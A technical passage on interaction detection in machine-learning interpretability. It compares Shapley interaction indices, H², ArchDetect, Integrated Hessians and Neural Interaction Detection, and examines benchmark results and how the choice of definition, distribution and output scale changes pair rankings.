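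For the prediction at an input of all ones, with a baseline of all zeros, pair A scores 0.4 whether the effect is pure, partial or full. Pair B scores 0 as a pure effect, 1 as a full effect, and 1/3 or 1/2 as a partial effect, depending on the index. Pair A therefore ranks above pair B by pure effect but below it by full effect. ArchDetect's score is the average of the squared pure effect and the squared full effect.

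The difference also appears in trained models. Fumagalli and colleagues trained XGBoost, a tree-ensemble method, on Californian house prices and measured how much features contribute to the variance of its predictions. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. The pure interaction of latitude and longitude was negative. A variance cannot be negative, so the negative value must come from covariances, which enter the Möbius coefficient of a variance when features are correlated. Fumagalli and colleagues interpret it as redundancy between the two coordinates.

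Even the sign of a contribution can change with the definition. The same researchers gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, because by itself it lowers the score. Its partial and full effects were positive, because it softens "bad" and strengthens "enjoyable".

### Why the axioms lead to different indices

The Shapley interaction indices all measure partial effects, and each is provably the only index that satisfies a certain list of axioms. The lists differ, so the proofs do not contradict each other.

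For single features, four axioms determine the Shapley value. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two functions to be the sums of their scores. Symmetry gives interchangeable features equal scores. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that changes nothing, and efficiency makes the scores add up to the payoff. When pairs also receive scores, many indices satisfy all four axioms, so each proposal needs additional requirements. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) compares the resulting lists of axioms.

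The extra requirement produces the shares tabulated earlier for a pair inside a product of m features:

- The Shapley interaction index uses the recursive axiom, which demands the difference between Shapley values described earlier. With one feature always present, the other m − 1 split the product equally. With it absent, the product is zero. The pair gets 1/(m − 1).
- Shapley-Taylor uses the interaction distribution axiom. At order 2, it gives single features nothing from a larger product. Symmetry makes the pairs equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs gets 2/(m(m − 1)).
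- Faith-Shap requires the scores to come from a regression on the payoffs. Together with the four axioms, this leaves only one possible set of weights.

The recursive axiom is incompatible with efficiency here. It starts from the Shapley values of the single features, which already add up to the whole payoff, so efficiency would require the interaction scores to sum to zero.

In a product of four features, each pair's share is 0.333 under the Shapley interaction index, 0.167 under Shapley-Taylor and 0.300 under Faith-Shap. A separate product of two features with a coefficient of 0.32 therefore ranks above these pairs under Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, but below them under the Shapley interaction index. With a coefficient of 0.2, it ranks above them only under Shapley-Taylor.

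The indices can also disagree about whether two features help or hinder each other. Tsai and colleagues have a milder version of their teamwork example, in which friction between each pair of the eleven people costs 0.1 instead of 0.2. A person working alone still produces nothing. For any two people, δ is 1.9 if nobody else is present, because together they can start the task. It is −1.1 if one other person is present, and −0.1 in every larger team. The score then depends on how much weight an index puts on the empty team:

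| Index | Weight on the empty team | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0.182 | +0.100 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.100 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0.045 | −0.091 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.002 | −0.114 |

The Banzhaf index gives every possible team the same weight. It drops efficiency and instead requires that when two players are merged into one, the merged player's score equals the sum of their separate scores.

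Tsai and colleagues consider −0.1 the natural answer because they built that much friction into the example. They also argue that the recursive and interaction distribution axioms are less natural than the original four. But a positive score is reasonable for someone who wants to know what two people can achieve starting from an empty team. The example favours Faith-Shap only if the aim is to describe teams of all sizes.

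Dhamdhere and colleagues defend efficiency with the majority vote described earlier. The Shapley interaction index, which gives the three pairs zero, gives the group of three −2. As features are added, the total of the scores over all groups grows without limit and alternates in sign, although the payoff is always 1. This is a good reason not to read the scores as shares of a prediction, but a weaker reason to prefer one ranking of pairs over another. The n-Shapley values restore efficiency by keeping the index at the highest order and adjusting only the lower orders. At order 2, this changes the scores of single features but not the ranking of pairs.

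### Values for the other features

Every score needs values for the features outside the group it is evaluating. Besides a baseline and the marginal distribution, which is the averaging used in partial dependence, Fumagalli and colleagues consider the conditional distribution, which supplies only values that occur together with the fixed ones. Combined with the pure, partial and full effects, these three sources give a grid in which most detectors have a place:

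| Source of values | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Möbius coefficient | Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap, Integrated Hessians | δ at the input |
| Marginal | H², interaction energy | Shapley indices on averaged payoffs | Superset measure |
| Conditional | Möbius coefficient of conditional averages | Shapley indices on conditional averages | PredDiff interaction score |

The superset measure adds up the variances of all terms that contain the pair. PredDiff is a method often used on image classifiers.

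The three sources agree if the features are independent, the function is linear in each feature separately, and the baseline sets every feature to its mean. Otherwise, choosing a different one can reverse a ranking. Under the marginal distribution, pair A's average δ exceeds pair B's when fewer than 40% of rows have x₅ = 1, so the same model can have different top pairs in two customer portfolios.

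The conditional distribution has a stranger effect, which is to make an additive function show an interaction. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. When x₂ is absent, the conditional choice replaces it with its expected value given x₁, which is ρx₁. The payoffs are then:

- neither feature: 0
- x₁ alone: (1 + ρ)x₁
- x₂ alone: (1 + ρ)x₂
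- both features: x₁ + x₂

The Möbius coefficient of the pair is the joint payoff minus the two single payoffs, which equals −ρ(x₁ + x₂). With a correlation of 0.9 and both features at 1, the prediction is 2 and the "interaction" is −1.8. The coefficient is negative because each single payoff already includes what that feature predicts about the other, so their sum counts the shared information twice. If the model also contains x₃x₄, with x₃ and x₄ independent of everything else and equal to 1, that real interaction has a coefficient of only 1. The conditional choice therefore ranks the additive pair first by size, whereas the marginal choice gives it zero.

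Fumagalli and colleagues observed the same leakage for single features. They fitted a correctly specified linear model to data with four features, one of which had no effect on the outcome. When all correlations were 0.9, the irrelevant feature had as large a pure conditional effect as the other three.

The marginal choice avoids this by breaking the dependence between features, but it queries the model on unlikely inputs. With a correlation of 0.9, almost no row has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, so the training data provide little evidence of what the model should return there. A score can then reflect the model's behaviour on inputs that no real case will have.

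*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition for dependent features. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. If the features have a bounded range and their joint density stays between two positive constants, every function with finite variance has exactly one such decomposition. Under this definition, x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, however strongly x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

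But this definition can give a real product a low score when its features are strongly correlated. If x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.9, x₁x₂ is close to x₁² on most of the data, and a sum of two one-feature functions can approximate it. The best such sum leaves 1.1% of the product's variance unexplained, or 0.020. A product of two independent features with a coefficient of 0.2 has a variance of 0.040 and would rank higher. Interaction energy on the partial dependence surface reverses the order, giving 1 for x₁x₂ and 0.040 for the weaker product.

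Correlation also makes scores that use the marginal distribution rank interactions differently. In the simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ have equal coefficients, and all the methods scored them equally at first. After the researchers raised the correlation of x₁ and x₂ to about 0.9, the H-statistic ranked x₂x₃ first, while an index based on Shapley interaction scores ranked x₁x₂ first. The H-statistic sums over actual rows, where the main effects of correlated features move together and enlarge its denominator. The formula Δ/(M + Δ) leaves out this effect because it weights the table as if the two features were independent.

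### The scale of the output

As with the claim rates earlier, exp(x₁ + x₂) contains an interaction and its logarithm does not. Logistic models raise the same issue, because an analyst can read their output as a probability p or as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds. There is no interaction on that scale. On the probability scale, the result depends on the starting point:

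| Log-odds with both features at 0 | Probability, both at 0 | One at 1 | Both at 1 | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.280 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |

The S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is the only reason the two features appear to reinforce each other for low-risk people and weaken each other for high-risk people.

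A change of scale can also reverse a ranking of interactions. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a claim rate as x₁ + x₂ + 0.2·x₃x₄, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the baseline is all zeros. On the log scale, the Möbius coefficient is 0 for the pair x₁, x₂ and 0.2 for the pair x₃, x₄. On the rate scale, the coefficients are 2.95 and 0.22. The model ranks policyholders by risk in the same order on both scales, so its ranking accuracy cannot show which scale is right.

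Some interactions remain after any increasing transformation of the output. If raising x₂ from one value to another increases the output for some people and lowers it for others, it still does so after the transformation. The transformed model therefore can't be additive, because in an additive function the same change in x₂ changes the output by the same amount for everyone. An interaction that changes only the size of an effect, and never its direction, may disappear under such a transformation.

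### Derivatives and weights

Scores built on second derivatives depend on details that barely affect the predictions. One such detail is the smoothing that ReLU networks need. The curve that Janizek and colleagues use for it is

SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz))/β,

which approaches max(0, z) as β grows. The second derivative is then largest near the point where the ReLU bends, and it fades quickly further away. How quickly depends on β, which the analyst chooses. Take

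f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + 3·max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1)

with all four features at 1. Between the inputs 0 and 1, δ is 0.5 for the first pair and 3 for the second. The second derivatives at the input are 0.235 and 0.590 when β = 1, and 0.066 and 0.001 when β = 10. A closer approximation to the real network thus puts the weaker pair first, because its bend lies nearer to the input.

Integrated Hessians are less affected by this because the path from the baseline crosses both bends. Their scores approach 0.108 and 0.520 as β grows, so the stronger pair still ranks first. However, they become harder to compute. For a network with a single SoftPlus unit, the proven bound on the number of steps along the path grows with the square of β.

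Even with smoothing, the plain Hessian can miss a strong interaction when a network's output is flat around the data. The earlier network, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on, is an example. If its high output is 1 and its low output is 0, δ is −2. Adding the term 0.01·x₃x₄ to this network can make the Hessian rank the much weaker interaction between x₃ and x₄ first at every data point.

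Neural Interaction Detection has the opposite weakness, since it can report an interaction where the function has none. The sum of two features can pass through two ReLU units:

x₁ + x₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

Both units receive both features with weights of size 1, and both have output weights of size 1. Each adds 1 to the pair's score, for a total of 2, although the function is additive. The network could instead use two separate units for each feature, which would compute the same sum and give a score of zero. Pruning units that cancel each other and have no effect would not remove the false score, because both units here contribute to the output.

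SoftPlus handles this case correctly because SoftPlus(z) − SoftPlus(−z) equals z for every β, so the second derivatives of the two units cancel exactly. The weight-based score is unaffected by one kind of redundancy, though. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights, including its constant term, and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the function nor the score.

### The case for each choice

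H² is the share of a pair's joint surface that two separate curves would miss, so it helps someone decide whether the curves can replace the surface. The curves miss 1.2% for pair B and a third for pair A. H² also has no units, so users can compare a model of prices with a model of claim counts. Users who read the share as a size will be misled, especially when the surface is nearly flat, but reporting the energy next to H² is enough to reveal the problem.

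Pure effects together reproduce the model's output exactly, so they suit people who want to rebuild the model from its terms. Full effects are better for ruling out interactions. With independent features, the superset measure is zero only if no term of any size contains the pair, whereas a pure effect can be zero for a pair that interacts strongly in a larger group. Partial effects condense the larger terms into a list short enough to read.

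An auditor may prefer the marginal distribution or a baseline, because under either, a feature the model ignores scores zero even if it correlates with one the model uses. The conditional distribution is more useful to a scientist who wants to know what can be learned from the features together, and it doesn't depend on predictions for impossible cases. A baseline suits a comparison between two people, such as why this applicant's score is lower than a typical applicant's.

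The log rate that Gao and Sun use for their additive tariff also makes residuals easy to interpret, since a residual of 0.012 is a change of about 1.2% in claims. But a hospital planning beds or an insurer setting aside money needs to know the expected number of cases, not its logarithm. On that scale, two risk factors whose effects multiply do interact, although they don't on the log scale.

The main advantage of reading weights is speed. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would need about 1,000 hours to score all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 inputs. Neural Interaction Detection doesn't need to query the model, so it can quickly produce a shortlist to check with a slower score.

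## Tests on functions whose interactions are known

Researchers can check whether a detector's ranking is right when they have written the function themselves. They label the pairs of features that share a term in the formula, then count how many of those pairs reach the top of the ranking. A low score can mean that the detector defines interaction strength differently from the labels, that it drew too few samples, or that the model trained on the function's data never learned the interaction. Published accuracy tables often don't separate these causes.

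### Six rankings on shared models

Gao and Sun ran the widest recent comparison, using twelve functions. Ten of them, F1 to F10, are the standard benchmark for Neural Interaction Detection. For each function, they drew 10,000 rows, trained models and ranked all feature pairs, repeating this with 32 random seeds. Recall@15 is the share of the labelled pairs that rank in the top 15. Average precision covers the whole ranking. For each labelled pair, they calculated what share of the pairs from the top of the ranking down to that pair are labelled, then averaged those shares.

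| Detector | Run on | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | shared XGBoost models | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | shared XGBoost models | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H² | shared XGBoost models | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Interaction energy | shared neural networks | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | shared neural networks | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | shared neural networks | 0.67 | 0.62 |
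| TreeSHAP-IQ | reference implementation | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago (contains ArchDetect) | reference implementation | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | reference implementation | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | reference implementation | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| hstats | reference implementation | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Iterative random forests | reference implementation | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The three XGBoost rows describe the same fitted models, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.48 comes from the detectors alone. Energy and H² use the same partial dependence surfaces and differ only in the division. TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to compute Shapley interaction values exactly, but it does no better than the energy, which is computed from predictions alone. The energy also finds more of the labelled pairs in the networks than in the XGBoost models. That difference comes from the models, since the energy's definition and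 the functions stay the same.

The last six rows are harder to interpret because these detectors did not use the same fitted models as the others. A gap between two of them, such as 0.72 for SHAP-IQ and 0.56 for Faith-Shap, may come from differences in the models or the number of samples as well as in the definitions. But rows that repeat a definition from higher up give nearly the same result as before. TreeSHAP-IQ again reaches 0.87, and hstats, an R package for the H-statistic, reaches 0.46.

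### How H² loses half of the labelled pairs

F4 has 30 features and therefore 435 pairs, ten of them labelled. In one run, those ten pairs had the ten largest energies. H² put only five of them in its top 15, and the other ten were pairs of features that do not appear in the formula.

The ten intruders have energies between 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, four to five orders of magnitude below the weakest labelled pair. But H² depends only on the ratio of main-effect energy to interaction energy. That ratio is between 8 and 42 for the intruders, so their H² is between 0.02 and 0.11. Among the labelled pairs, the ratio reaches 112, which gives an H² of 0.009.

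In 96 of the runs, Gao and Sun compared every labelled pair with every unlabelled pair, 353,744 comparisons in total. The energy ordered 99.4% of them correctly, and H² reversed the order in 7.5% of those. In the reversed comparisons, the median ratio was 736 for labelled pairs and 103 for unlabelled pairs.

An error rate of 7.5% is enough to cut recall in half because a function like F4 has about 425 unlabelled pairs, and 7.5% of them is 32, enough to fill a top-15 list twice. The choice of accuracy measure matters a great deal as a result. A common alternative is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen labelled pair outranks a randomly chosen unlabelled one, with ties counting as half. By that measure, H² would score about 0.92 on these runs and look like a good detector.

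### Scores near 0.5 on large ANDs

In 2024, Li and colleagues published a table of AUC scores that appears to show that several established detectors do no better than chance. The test uses four functions of 40 features, taken from the paper that introduced ArchDetect. Every feature is 1 at the input and −1 at the baseline. Three of the functions contain ANDs, terms that return 1 when every feature in them has its required value and −1 otherwise. All four include the sum of the 40 features, which adds no interaction.

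- "Products" contains only products of two features.
- "Input ANDs" has two ANDs of 20 features each, with ten features in common. Both require input values.
- "Baseline AND" is the same, except that one of the two ANDs requires baseline values.
- "Mixed AND" has a three-feature AND that requires two input values and one baseline value, plus a 20-feature AND of input values.

| Function | ArchDetect | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction index | Neural Interaction Detection | Two-way ANOVA |
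|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Input ANDs | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Baseline AND | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Mixed AND | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Two-way ANOVA is a classical test of whether the group means for two features are additive. Li and colleagues also list their own score, which is 1.0 for every function.

The results in the two Shapley columns cannot come from the indices as defined, because calculating either index exactly would give an AUC of 1.0. An AND of 20 input values equals a constant plus 2 times a product of 20 on/off features. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair in a product of m features a share of 1/(m − 1), so each pair in the AND should get 2/19, or about 0.105. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each of these pairs a much smaller score, 4/380 or about 0.011. Both indices give exactly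 zero to pairs that share no AND, so every labelled pair would rank above every other pair.

The likely explanation is estimation error. In an appendix, Tsang and colleagues write that both indices rely on "random contexts", and describe Shapley-Taylor as using random feature orderings. For a given ordering, δ uses only the features that come before both members of the pair. In an AND of 20 input values, δ is non-zero only if all 18 other features are present. Each ordering therefore detects only one of the 190 pairs, the two features that come last. On average, it takes about 1,100 orderings for every pair to come last at least once.

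An AND of baseline values is easier, because δ is non-zero when none of the other 18 features is present. Each ordering then detects 19 pairs, those that contain whichever of the 20 features comes first. These counts lead to a prediction for the AUC after any number of orderings, if pairs are ranked by the size of their score regardless of sign:

| Shapley-Taylor AUC | Input ANDs | Baseline AND | Mixed AND |
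|---|---|---|---|
| Expected after 1 random ordering | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Reported in the preprint, June 2020 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Expected after 20 random orderings | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Reported in the conference version, 2020 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Exact calculation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The match is hard to explain without sampling, though it does not prove how many orderings the experiments used. The score for the baseline AND rose from 0.53 in the preprint to 0.78 in the conference version, although neither the index nor the functions changed. In the conference version, Tsang and colleagues attribute the low scores to detectors being "not designed to detect" these interactions. That cannot explain the low scores of the Shapley indices, which detect these interactions when computed exactly. Li and colleagues' table keeps the low scores and is close to the preprint throughout.

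The Shapley interaction index scores 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 in all three papers. An estimator would get these scores if it found the three pairs in the small AND and none in the large ones. More samples might not help if the estimator draws them badly. If it samples contexts using the index's own weights, all 18 other features are present in one context out of 19 on average, so it has a 99.6% chance of detecting a given pair with 100 contexts. If it instead includes each feature by a coin flip, all 18 are present in one context out of 262,144 on average.

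ANOVA and Neural Interaction Detection have a different problem, because they depend on a dataset. If each feature in a row is 1 or −1 with equal probability, a 20-feature AND is true in about one row in a million. A training set of ordinary size would probably contain no such row, so neither the group means nor the weights of a trained network could reflect the interaction. Li and colleagues trained a network on data from the mixed AND function and obtained an AUC of 0.56 from its weights. They describe the network as accurate but unable to preserve the true interactions. If the large AND is almost never true, the network can miss it with almost no loss of accuracy.

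A detector can also score 0.5 because of how it defines an interaction, even with no estimation error. The baseline Möbius coefficient assigns a 20-feature AND of input values entirely to the group of 20 and gives each pair zero, so even if computed exactly it would have an AUC of 0.50 on the input ANDs. More samples would raise the AUC of the Shapley indices to 1.0 on that function, but the Möbius coefficient would stay at 0.50.

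The products are easy for almost every detector because their δ is the same in every context. A single sample then gives the exact answer, and it makes little difference how a definition weights the contexts.

### A benchmark built around two contexts

ArchDetect doesn't use random sampling because its two contexts, the input and the baseline, are fixed. It still reaches 1.0 because every labelled interaction in the four functions is visible in at least one of these contexts. In the small mixed AND, for example, the two features that must be at their input values interact when the third is at the baseline. Each also interacts with the third when the other is at its input value.

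Tsang and colleagues deliberately chose functions with interactions they describe as "suited for the desired contexts", so the test confirms that ArchDetect does what its designers intended. Li and colleagues' perfect score adds little independent evidence because they set up their measure "in the same context".

The result reverses if the test function is changed slightly, to an AND that requires three features to be at their input values and three at their baseline values. For any pair of these six features, the AND can be true only when the other four are a mix of input and baseline values. Neither of ArchDetect's contexts has such a mix, so ArchDetect scores all 15 pairs zero and has an AUC of 0.5. The exact Shapley interaction index scores a pair 0.1 if both features need the same kind of value and −0.067 otherwise. All 15 pairs rank above the unrelated pairs by absolute value, so the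 index has an AUC of 1.0.

The six-feature AND breaks ArchDetect's assumption about mixed contexts, so whether it is a fair test depends on whether that assumption suits the data. The assumption is plausible when the baseline is blank words in a sentence, but in a table of customers the baseline may be a real or typical person. A rule for young drivers with new cars who live outside a city could then easily mix values from the two people being compared.

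### Remove and Retrain

Janizek and colleagues had earlier tried to measure the quality of a ranking by adapting Remove and Retrain, a benchmark for single-feature scores. They removed the interactions that a detector ranked highest in each sample, trained a new network on the altered data, and measured how much the error grew. A better ranking should make the error rise faster.

The data had ten independent, normally distributed features. The outcome was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each computed from a different one of the 45 possible pairs of features. The test covered five kinds of term: the product of the two features, their maximum, their minimum, and the hyperbolic tangent or cosine of their sum. A three-layer network predicted the outcome with a correlation above 0.99.

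The tests compared Integrated Hessians with the Hessian at the input, Neural Interaction Detection, a network-specific method called contextual decomposition, and an approximate Shapley interaction index. According to the text, Integrated Hessians beat all four on every kind of term. But according to the caption of the plot for the hyperbolic tangent, it beat all except the Shapley index, which takes much more computation.

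The same paper compared the detectors' scores with the true interactions on two smaller datasets, each with five independent features. The outcome was the sum of all pairwise products in one dataset and a sum of pairwise minimum and maximum functions in the other. Integrated Hessians had the highest rank correlation with the true interactions on both.

Such results depend on what the experimenter regards as the true strength of an interaction. For a term c·xᵢxⱼ and a baseline of zero, the second derivative is c at every input, while Integrated Hessians gives c·xᵢxⱼ/4. If true strength means the amount a term adds to one prediction, Integrated Hessians ranks the terms in a sum of this kind perfectly, while the plain Hessian would give a high rank to a term with a large coefficient even when both features are close to zero. If true strength means the coefficient, the plain Hessian is exact,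 and the ranking by Integrated Hessians changes from one input to the next. Remove and Retrain works through the interactions sample by sample, so it favors detectors that measure contributions to individual predictions.

Retraining also means that the rise in error measures how much a new network loses without certain interactions in the data, which is only indirect evidence of what the original network used. The two should be close when the network fits this well and the features are independent.

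### Errors of the detector and errors of the model

Several simulations from 2026 separate these errors by running the detector on the true function. Oh did this for a method that compares a feature's effect alone with its effect alongside the other features. The method scores a pair by averaging δ over rows of background data while all other features keep their input values. On the true functions, it found all the interactions and no false ones, and its scores correlated at 0.99 with values derived from the formulas.

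On fitted models, between 86% and 91% of the method's top-ranked pairs were correct. Dedicated detectors, including Shapley interaction values and the H-statistic, reached 91% to 95%. The method made no mistakes on the true functions, so its errors on the fitted models come from differences introduced by training, such as the jagged surfaces of tree ensembles.

In another test, Oh used labels that describe how two features interact, which no pairwise score can express. Suppose two features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a detector fills in absent features with their average effect. For an OR with both features at 1, the payoffs give an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. For an AND with one feature at 1 and the other at 0, they give 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. In the OR, each feature makes the other unnecessary, while in the AND, the feature at 0 switches the other off. Interaction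 values alone never distinguished these two situations in the experiments. A set of rules that also used each feature's separate effects identified them in 74% to 76% of cases. The rules worked about as well with Shapley interaction values, so the scores had not failed as measures of strength, but the labels describe the type of interaction rather than its strength.

The settings in *SAILS* (2026) isolate the effect of correlation. Each has nine features, three of which do not appear in the formula. Two settings use the same formula and differ only in how the features are correlated. In the correlated one, a feature that interacts with several others has a correlation of about 0.85 with one of the irrelevant features. If the detector reports an interaction with that irrelevant feature, the detector itself must be at fault, because it runs on the true function and not on a model that could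 have learned a false pattern.

A fitted model may well have learned an interaction that the formula doesn't contain. Gao and Sun trained models on data with a single interaction, x₀x₁, plus noisy copies of both features that had a correlation of 0.9 with the originals. XGBoost spread part of the interaction over pairs that contained a copy. In 19 of 20 runs, two of these pairs made the final list alongside the true pair, even though a pair was selected only if a second model, trained on separate data, reproduced it. They were about a seventh as strong as the true pair. Neural networks mostly avoided this, and the final list contained only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. The XGBoost models do contain the pairs with copies, although the formula doesn't, so a benchmark that counts these pairs as errors penalizes the detector for describing the model correctly.

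The same problem appears when the true function has no interactions. In every XGBoost run on additive data, about three pairs had an energy of at least 2% of the spread of the predictions. A detector that reported no interactions would agree with the true function but miss the interactions in the model.

Measuring sampling error requires a third comparison, between repeated estimates on the same model. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) trains several models on separate samples and repeats the estimation several times for each model. It studies the effects of single features, but the design would work for interaction scores too. The paper also proves a result for estimates built from differences in predictions within small ranges of a feature. The sampling variance within each range comes only from that feature's interactions, because if the feature acts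 additively, every row in the range gives the same difference.

Pairs behave similarly. In the five-feature function used earlier, a single random context gives the exact Shapley interaction index of the pair (x₁, x₂), which is 0.4. The index of (x₃, x₄), 0.5, is an average of zeros and ones, so its estimate varies. With ten random contexts, the estimate for (x₃, x₄) falls below 0.4 in 17% of runs and equals 0.4 in another 21%. With 100 contexts, it falls below 0.4 in about 2% of runs. Two detectors that use ten contexts each could therefore disagree about these pairs even if both were estimating the same index.

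### Which pairs deserve the label

F1 to F10 label two features as interacting if they share a term in the formula, however weak the interaction is. The convention also splits larger terms into pairs. Gao and Sun computed the strength of every labelled pair from the true functions, as the root mean square of the pair's residual table relative to the spread of the function. Of the 104 labelled pairs, 40 fall below 2%. Their results by function imply the following counts:

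| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 11 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 104 |
| Above 2% of the spread | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 64 |

The functions F6, F7 and F9 account for 28 of the 40 weak pairs. On F7, a detector could find every interaction above 2% and still miss 11 of the 14 labelled pairs.

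Thirty-eight of the weak pairs come from splitting larger terms into pairs, and each pair's interaction weakens quickly as the term grows. Suppose ten independent features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the function is their sum plus x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. The product creates ten labelled pairs. On the partial dependence surface of any one pair, the product of the other three features averages ½ × ½ × ½, so the interaction is an eighth as strong as it would be in a product of two. Its strength is 1.1% of the function's spread, compared with 8.1% if the last term were only x₁x₂.

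The remaining two weak pairs do not interact at all, because their terms are additive when the features lie between 0 and 1. For example, |a + b| equals a + b when neither feature is negative. A detector that correctly gives such a pair a score of zero loses credit.

The choice of labels changes the results considerably. Gao and Sun's selection method keeps a pair only if two separately trained models agree on it. With XGBoost, it found 62% of all labelled pairs but 91% of those above 2%. With a neural network, it found 66% and 100%. A rival method, DIAMOND, which compares features with artificial copies of them, found about 30% of all labelled pairs and between 45% and 47% of those above 2%.

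However, the new labels are also biased, because their 2% cutoff is the minimum strength that the selection method requires, and the labels and the method both measure strength on the same partial dependence surfaces. Gao and Sun repeated the comparison with a cutoff of 1%. Their method then found 76% to 81% of the pairs and DIAMOND found 38%, so the lead does not depend on the exact cutoff.

Changing the cutoff does not test the choice of surface, though. Labels based on energy would mark the three pairs in x₁x₂x₃ as non-interacting whenever the features average to zero. ArchDetect gives each of these pairs a score of 0.5 when the input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so its detections would count as false positives under those labels.

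## Why equally accurate models can contain different interactions

A low error shows only that a model's predictions are close to the outcomes on inputs like those in the data. Two models can have equally low error and still combine their features differently. This matters on real data, where there is no formula to check a model's interactions against and analysts tend to trust them because the model predicts well.

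### From important features to interactions

Breiman (2001) named the Rashomon effect, in which many different models have about the same error, and gave several examples. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could change a decision tree a great deal while hardly changing its test error. A small neural network, trained 100 times from different starting weights, reached 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Breiman was worried that the solutions differed in which variables mattered.

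Fisher and colleagues measure how much good models can differ in their reliance on a feature. Model reliance is a model's loss after scrambling the feature, divided by its ordinary loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, analysts can drop the feature without losing much accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it. The range does not depend on which training algorithm an analyst uses to pick a model from the class.

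Separate ranges don't show whether a model can rely less on one feature by relying more on another. For that, Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, plot the reliances of each good model on all features together. In one of their illustrations, a linear model has two features, all variables have variance 1, and the outcome has a correlation of 0.4 with x₁ and 0.5 with x₂. Their tolerance is 5% of the lowest error. The formulas for linear regression then show when a good model can ignore x₁:

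| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Lowest error | Highest error allowed | Error without x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.620 | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 0.656 | 0.689 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.756 | 0.750 |

Only in the last row does the model without x₁ belong to the set, because x₂ then carries enough of the same information.

*Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) extended the cloud to Shapley-based scores, and Li and colleagues extended it to interactions. Li and colleagues score an interaction as the rise in loss from scrambling two features together, minus the rises from scrambling each one separately. They look at the range of this score across the set of equally accurate models.

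### An additive model that imitates a product

Correlation can hide an interaction in the same way that it makes a feature dispensable. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation ρ, and the outcome is exactly x₁x₂. The product can be rewritten as

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½(x₁ − x₂)².

The first part is additive. The second is small when ρ is high, because x₁ and x₂ are then nearly equal in most rows.

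The weight ½ is close to the best one but not exactly right. To find the best, fit c(x₁² + x₂²) plus a constant by least squares. Other functions of one feature don't help, because for normal variables the product correlates only with the quadratic part of such a function. The fit needs four quantities:

- Var(x₁x₂) = 1 + ρ²
- Var(x₁²) = 2
- Cov(x₁², x₂²) = 2ρ²
- Cov(x₁x₂, x₁²) = 2ρ

At the best fit, the model and the outcome have the same covariance with x₁². This gives c(2 + 2ρ²) = 2ρ, so c = ρ/(1 + ρ²). The model explains a variance of 4ρc = 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²) and leaves

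1 + ρ² − 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²) = (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²).

Dividing by the total variance, 1 + ρ², gives the unexplained share, (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²)².

At ρ = 0.9, the best additive model is 0.497(x₁² + x₂²) − 0.094, and it misses the 1.1% of the variance mentioned earlier. Yet H² is 1 for the product model and 0 for the additive model. In the product model, averaging x₁x₂ over either feature gives zero for every value of the other, so both one-feature curves are flat and the whole surface is interaction.

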